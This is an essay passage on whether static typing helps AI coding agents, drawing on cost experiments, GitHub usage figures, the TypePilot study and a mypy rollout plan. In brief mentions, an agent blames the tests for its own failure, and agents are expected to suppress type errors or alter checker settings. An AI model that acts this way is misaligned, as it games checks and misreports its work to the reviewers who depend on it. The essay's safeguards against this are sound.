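Models do have trouble with some less common typed languages. Wu and colleagues report that in less familiar languages, agents repeatedly write code that doesn't compile. In Endoh's experiment, only three of 600 runs failed their tests, two in Rust and one in Haskell. In one of the Rust failures, the agent claimed the tests were wrong. Three failures are too few to compare languages. The objection hardly applies to TypeScript, which models write about as well as JavaScript.

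Dynamic languages don't seem to be cheaper because their code is shorter. Endoh's OCaml programs averaged 216 lines, about the same as the Ruby ones at 219, but cost $0.58 instead of $0.36. The Haskell programs averaged 224 lines and cost $0.74. He thinks the model used more tokens for reasoning in OCaml and Haskell.

Endoh also argues that waiting 60 seconds instead of 30 can break a developer's concentration. This is a good reason to skip strict checking while someone is trying out ideas with an agent. The delay matters less when the agent works unattended and a person reviews the pull request later.

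Endoh's data gives mixed support to the common reply that types save effort once a project exists. His agents first built a program and then extended it. Strict mypy made the first stage 60% slower and the second 74% slower, so the agent gained no visible advantage from the types it had already written. TypeScript was 94% slower than JavaScript in the first stage and 40% slower in the second, but project setup may have caused part of the early delay. All of these programs were tiny at the end of the first stage, so they can't show what happens in a large codebase.

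*AI's favorite coding language is also the most expensive* describes a test in which Claude Code added the same feature to existing packages in Ruby, TypeScript and Python. Ruby was generally the fastest and used the fewest tokens, with TypeScript a close second. Python did badly until the developer made some changes. The results don't divide along static and dynamic lines, and the packages may have differed in other ways that affected the agent.

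The claim about tests matters most, because a type checker adds little to correctness if the agent's tests already find the same faults. None of the published experiments described so far measures this overlap for coding agents, but a team can measure it on its own code.

### Who wants stricter types

平田 (2026), in *GitHubで人気の言語ランキング「PythonがTypeScriptに抜かれた」ことの意味*, describes interviews in which two language designers gave different views on types and AI. Anders Hejlsberg, the lead architect of TypeScript, said that a model converting half a million lines of code may make things up, but that types let people and agents verify the result. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, saw no need to hurry into stricter typing for AI's benefit and expected AI to adapt to people. He thinks models' training data contains little annotated Python because tutorials rarely teach annotations, but says models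 annotate code correctly when asked. If they do, a Python team can require types without waiting for the language to change.

Enyedi's preprint *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (March 2026) makes a broader case for types. It proposes collections of software components that people have reviewed and certified. Agents would build programs from these components, and a compiler would check that the connecting code respected each one's declared inputs and outputs. Types suit this purpose well, but the paper doesn't measure the benefit. It cites GitHub's post for the claim that typed languages reduce later fixes, although the post gives no data on fixes.

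Many of these people have an interest in the answer. Hejlsberg and van Rossum were defending languages they created, and Endoh helps develop Ruby. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which develops TypeScript.

### What TypeScript's growth shows

In August 2025, TypeScript overtook Python and JavaScript to become the most used language on GitHub. GitHub's *Octoverse* report for that year linked the rise to developers wanting more reliable AI-assisted code, but noted that nearly every major framework for building web interfaces now starts new projects in TypeScript. Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub’s #1 Programming Language in 2025* reports that TypeScript's contributors grew by 66% in a year to 2.63 million, only about 42,000 more than Python's.

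TypeScript stayed first in GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026). @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese summary of the report, compares repositories that showed signs of agent use with those that didn't. TypeScript was more often the main language in repositories with signs of agent use, but the gap was almost as large among repositories created before 2026 (27% against 17%) as among those created in 2026 (35% against 24%).

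Other figures fit the explanation poorly. AI was involved in about 40% to 44% of merged pull requests in TypeScript, Python and Rust, compared with 21% to 34% in Java, C# and C++. If developers who use AI were mainly looking for static types, we would not expect Python to rank above Java, C# and C++. The number of AI-generated projects that used Bash, a command language without static types, grew by 206% in 2025. Agents also use TypeScript more than any other language when nobody specifies one, so some of its growth comes from the models' defaults rather than developers' decisions.

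Even if every new user had chosen TypeScript for its types, that would only show that they expected a benefit, not that they had fewer bugs or spent less time on review.

### Types that carry more of the requirement

A type such as `int` leaves out most of what a team knows about a value. TypePilot tests whether models write safer Scala when the types express more of that knowledge. One copy of a model writes the code, a second lists its vulnerabilities, and a third rewrites the code to address them using Scala's types. Qwen2.5-Coder's first version of a function that averages people's ages accepted any list of whole numbers. The rewritten version accepted only `Age` values, and the code that created them rejected numbers outside the range 0 to 120.

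The researchers compared this with a plain request and with a single request that mentioned safety and types, using nine small tasks. Some tasks tested invalid input, such as a negative age. Others tested *injection*, in which an attacker submits text that the program treats as part of a command, a web page or an address.

| | Plain request | Request mentioning safety and types | TypePilot |
|---|---|---|---|
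| Unusual or invalid inputs handled | 6 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Programs judged safe from injection | 1 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Injection-task programs that compiled and worked | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

*Totals for three coding models, counted from the published results. Partial successes are left out.*

These are large improvements, but types may not be the reason for them. TypePilot also showed the model a list of faults in its own code, which the other requests didn't include. To separate the effect of the types from that of the list, researchers would have to give a model the same list and let it fix the faults without special types.

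Sternfeld and colleagues judged the programs by hand, and some of their judgments are doubtful. With TypePilot, CodeLlama wrote a matrix function that passed three checks on unusual inputs but gave wrong results for ordinary ones. They also count a plain file-search program as open to injection. But the code they print passes the file name to the search tool as a separate argument, without a command shell, so an attacker couldn't use it to add a command.

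The typed version of that program has a gap too. Its search function accepts only a `ValidFilename`, and the usual way to create one checks the name's characters. But the printed code leaves the class's constructor open, so other code can write `new Filename(...)` and skip the check. A reviewer has to look at how a program can create such a value as well as where it uses one.

Python can run the check whenever code creates the value in the normal way:

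```python
from dataclasses import dataclass

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Percent:
    value: int

    def __post_init__(self) -> None:
        if not 0 <= self.value <= 100:
            raise ValueError("Percentage out of range")
```

If `discounted` required a `Percent`, mypy would report a call that passed a plain number, and creating `Percent(8000)` would stop the program. The body would have to use `percent.value`, and each caller would have to create a `Percent`. That extra work is worthwhile for money, units and anything that ends up in a command, but probably not for a loop counter.

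### Four levels of requirement

The table gives four possible rules and the settings that enforce them.

| Requirement | Python | TypeScript | Main cost | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types on public interfaces | mypy's `disallow_untyped_defs = true` for modules that other code imports | The typescript-eslint rule `explicit-module-boundary-types` | Reviewing signatures | Stable old code, or a library that many scripts share |
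| Strict checking of new code | `strict = true`, with a list of exempt old modules | `"strict": true`, `"allowJs": true` and `"checkJs": false`, with new files in TypeScript | Connecting new code to untyped code | An old project that is still growing |
| Strict checking of the whole repository | `strict = true` and no exemptions | `"strict": true` and no unchecked JavaScript | Rewriting old code that the checker can't follow | A new project, or one where failures are expensive |
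| A change of language | Move to Go, Java or Rust, for example | Move from JavaScript to TypeScript, or from either to another language | Rewriting, new libraries and the team's lost experience | A separate component with a small, stable interface |

Requiring types on interfaces gives readers most of the likely benefit with the least effort. But it only weakly constrains what agents write, because most of the code may remain untyped.

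When mypy's strict mode is applied to new Python code, it reports typed code that calls a function without annotations, so an agent working in a new file will get errors about old functions it never touched. The agent may suppress these errors. Annotating the interfaces of the old modules first prevents most of them.

Pohle planned three phases for a whole JavaScript repository: basic checks, then `noImplicitAny`, and finally the strict option. The last phase also includes regression tests or manual verification.

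GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built* suggests that a team using AI may gain more from adding types to its existing JavaScript than from changing its model or tools. A team could test this on its own tasks.

Changing languages can make sense for a new component. In Endoh's experiment, the Go and Java programs cost $0.50 each, compared with $0.57 for strictly typed Python. Those figures don't include the cost of replacing working code or the libraries it uses. A team whose service relies on Python's AI libraries would have trouble switching, and nearly half of new AI projects on GitHub were mainly in Python in August 2025.

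### A 50,000-line Python service

Suppose agents maintain an untyped Python service called `shop`. They produce 400 merged pull requests a quarter, and the team finds about 50 bugs in the merged code over the same period. A sensible goal is to have types on the interfaces of old modules and strict checking of new files. The team could proceed in this order:

1. **Record the starting point.** Collect the last quarter's bugs, the cost and time of each pull request, and the time people spent on review. Count the `TypeError` and `AttributeError` crashes in the service's logs, since a checker can often prevent these.
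2. **Test a sample of old bugs.** Take 50 recent bugs in agent-written code and see how many a checker would have reported. If it would have reported only two, the true share is probably between 1% and 14%, and the team might stop after annotating the interfaces.
3. **Run mypy without blocking anything.** Set `check_untyped_defs = true` so that it also looks inside functions without annotations. Install type declarations for libraries, and save the list of existing errors.
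4. **Annotate the old interfaces.** The agent handles one module per pull request, and a person who knows the module approves the types. A script removes the annotations from both versions and compares the rest, as Pohle's system did for JavaScript. Some Python code, including data classes and Pydantic models, uses annotations at run time, so that code also needs tests.
5. **Make new files strict.** Exempt the old modules, and block the merge when mypy fails.
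6. **Shorten the list of exemptions.** Start with the modules that agents change most. Pair modules of similar size and activity, and toss a coin to decide which of each pair goes first. For one quarter, the other module provides a comparison that uses the same agents and models.

At the fifth step, the settings could look like this, with every old module on the list:

```toml
[tool.mypy]
strict = true

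[[tool.mypy.overrides]]
module = ["shop.billing.*", "shop.reports.*"]
ignore_errors = true
```

Any new module outside those packages is automatically checked strictly. But a new file inside `shop.billing` would be exempt, so the team should either list old files individually or put new code elsewhere. `ignore_errors` would also hide mistakes in the interfaces the agent just annotated. The team should therefore keep running the earlier, looser check on the old modules as a separate job and block new errors there.

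The written rule can be short:

> Every function that another module imports has a type for each parameter and for its result, and a person approves those types. New files pass mypy's strict mode. Agents don't change the checker's settings or the list of exempt modules. A person approves each new `Any`, cast or suppression. The program validates outside data before giving it a specific type. The team reviews this rule after two quarters.

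The instructions in the agent's prompt should match this text, but the server has to enforce it.

### Measuring whether the rule works

The total number of bugs is a poor way to judge the rule. If a team usually found 50 bugs a quarter and types prevented 15% of them, it would find seven or eight fewer. The total could easily differ by 10 between two quarters by chance alone, and a new model or a different kind of work could change it further.

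The team can instead measure what the checker adds to the tests. For 100 tasks in strict files, the agent writes the annotations but doesn't run mypy. After the agent has passed the tests and reported that it is finished, the team runs mypy, and a person decides whether each error is a real fault the tests missed or only a wrong annotation.

Suppose six of the 100 tasks have such a fault. At that rate, 24 of the quarter's 400 pull requests would have one, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 50. If the rule adds $2.50 to the cost of each pull request, it costs $1,000 for the quarter, or about $42 per affected pull request. That equals 42 minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour, so the rule is worth its cost if such a fault usually takes longer than that to find and fix later. Review would have caught some of these faults anyway, and the team should also count the time people spend approving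 types, both of which raise the 42-minute threshold.

The team should decide beforehand which results would make it relax or drop the rule:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| mypy finds almost no real faults after the tests have passed | Drop strict checking and keep types on interfaces |
| The agent solves fewer tasks under the rule, by more than the team had agreed to accept | Drop strict checking for that model, and test the next model again |
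| The agent silences more errors than it fixes | Suspend strict checking until the team can block the escape hatches |
| Reviews take longer and miss as many faults as before | Stop requiring annotations that the checker can infer |
| Each fault costs more to catch than to fix later | Drop the rule, except where a fault could cause serious harm |

A sample of 100 tasks may be too small to justify dropping the rule. Even if mypy found nothing in them, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, or 12 affected pull requests a quarter. If it found nothing in 300 tasks, that upper limit would fall to about 1%. The team should also repeat the test when it changes models.

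If the team drops strict checking, it can keep the annotations on interfaces as long as mypy still checks them. It should remove annotations that nothing checks, since they can become wrong as the code changes.
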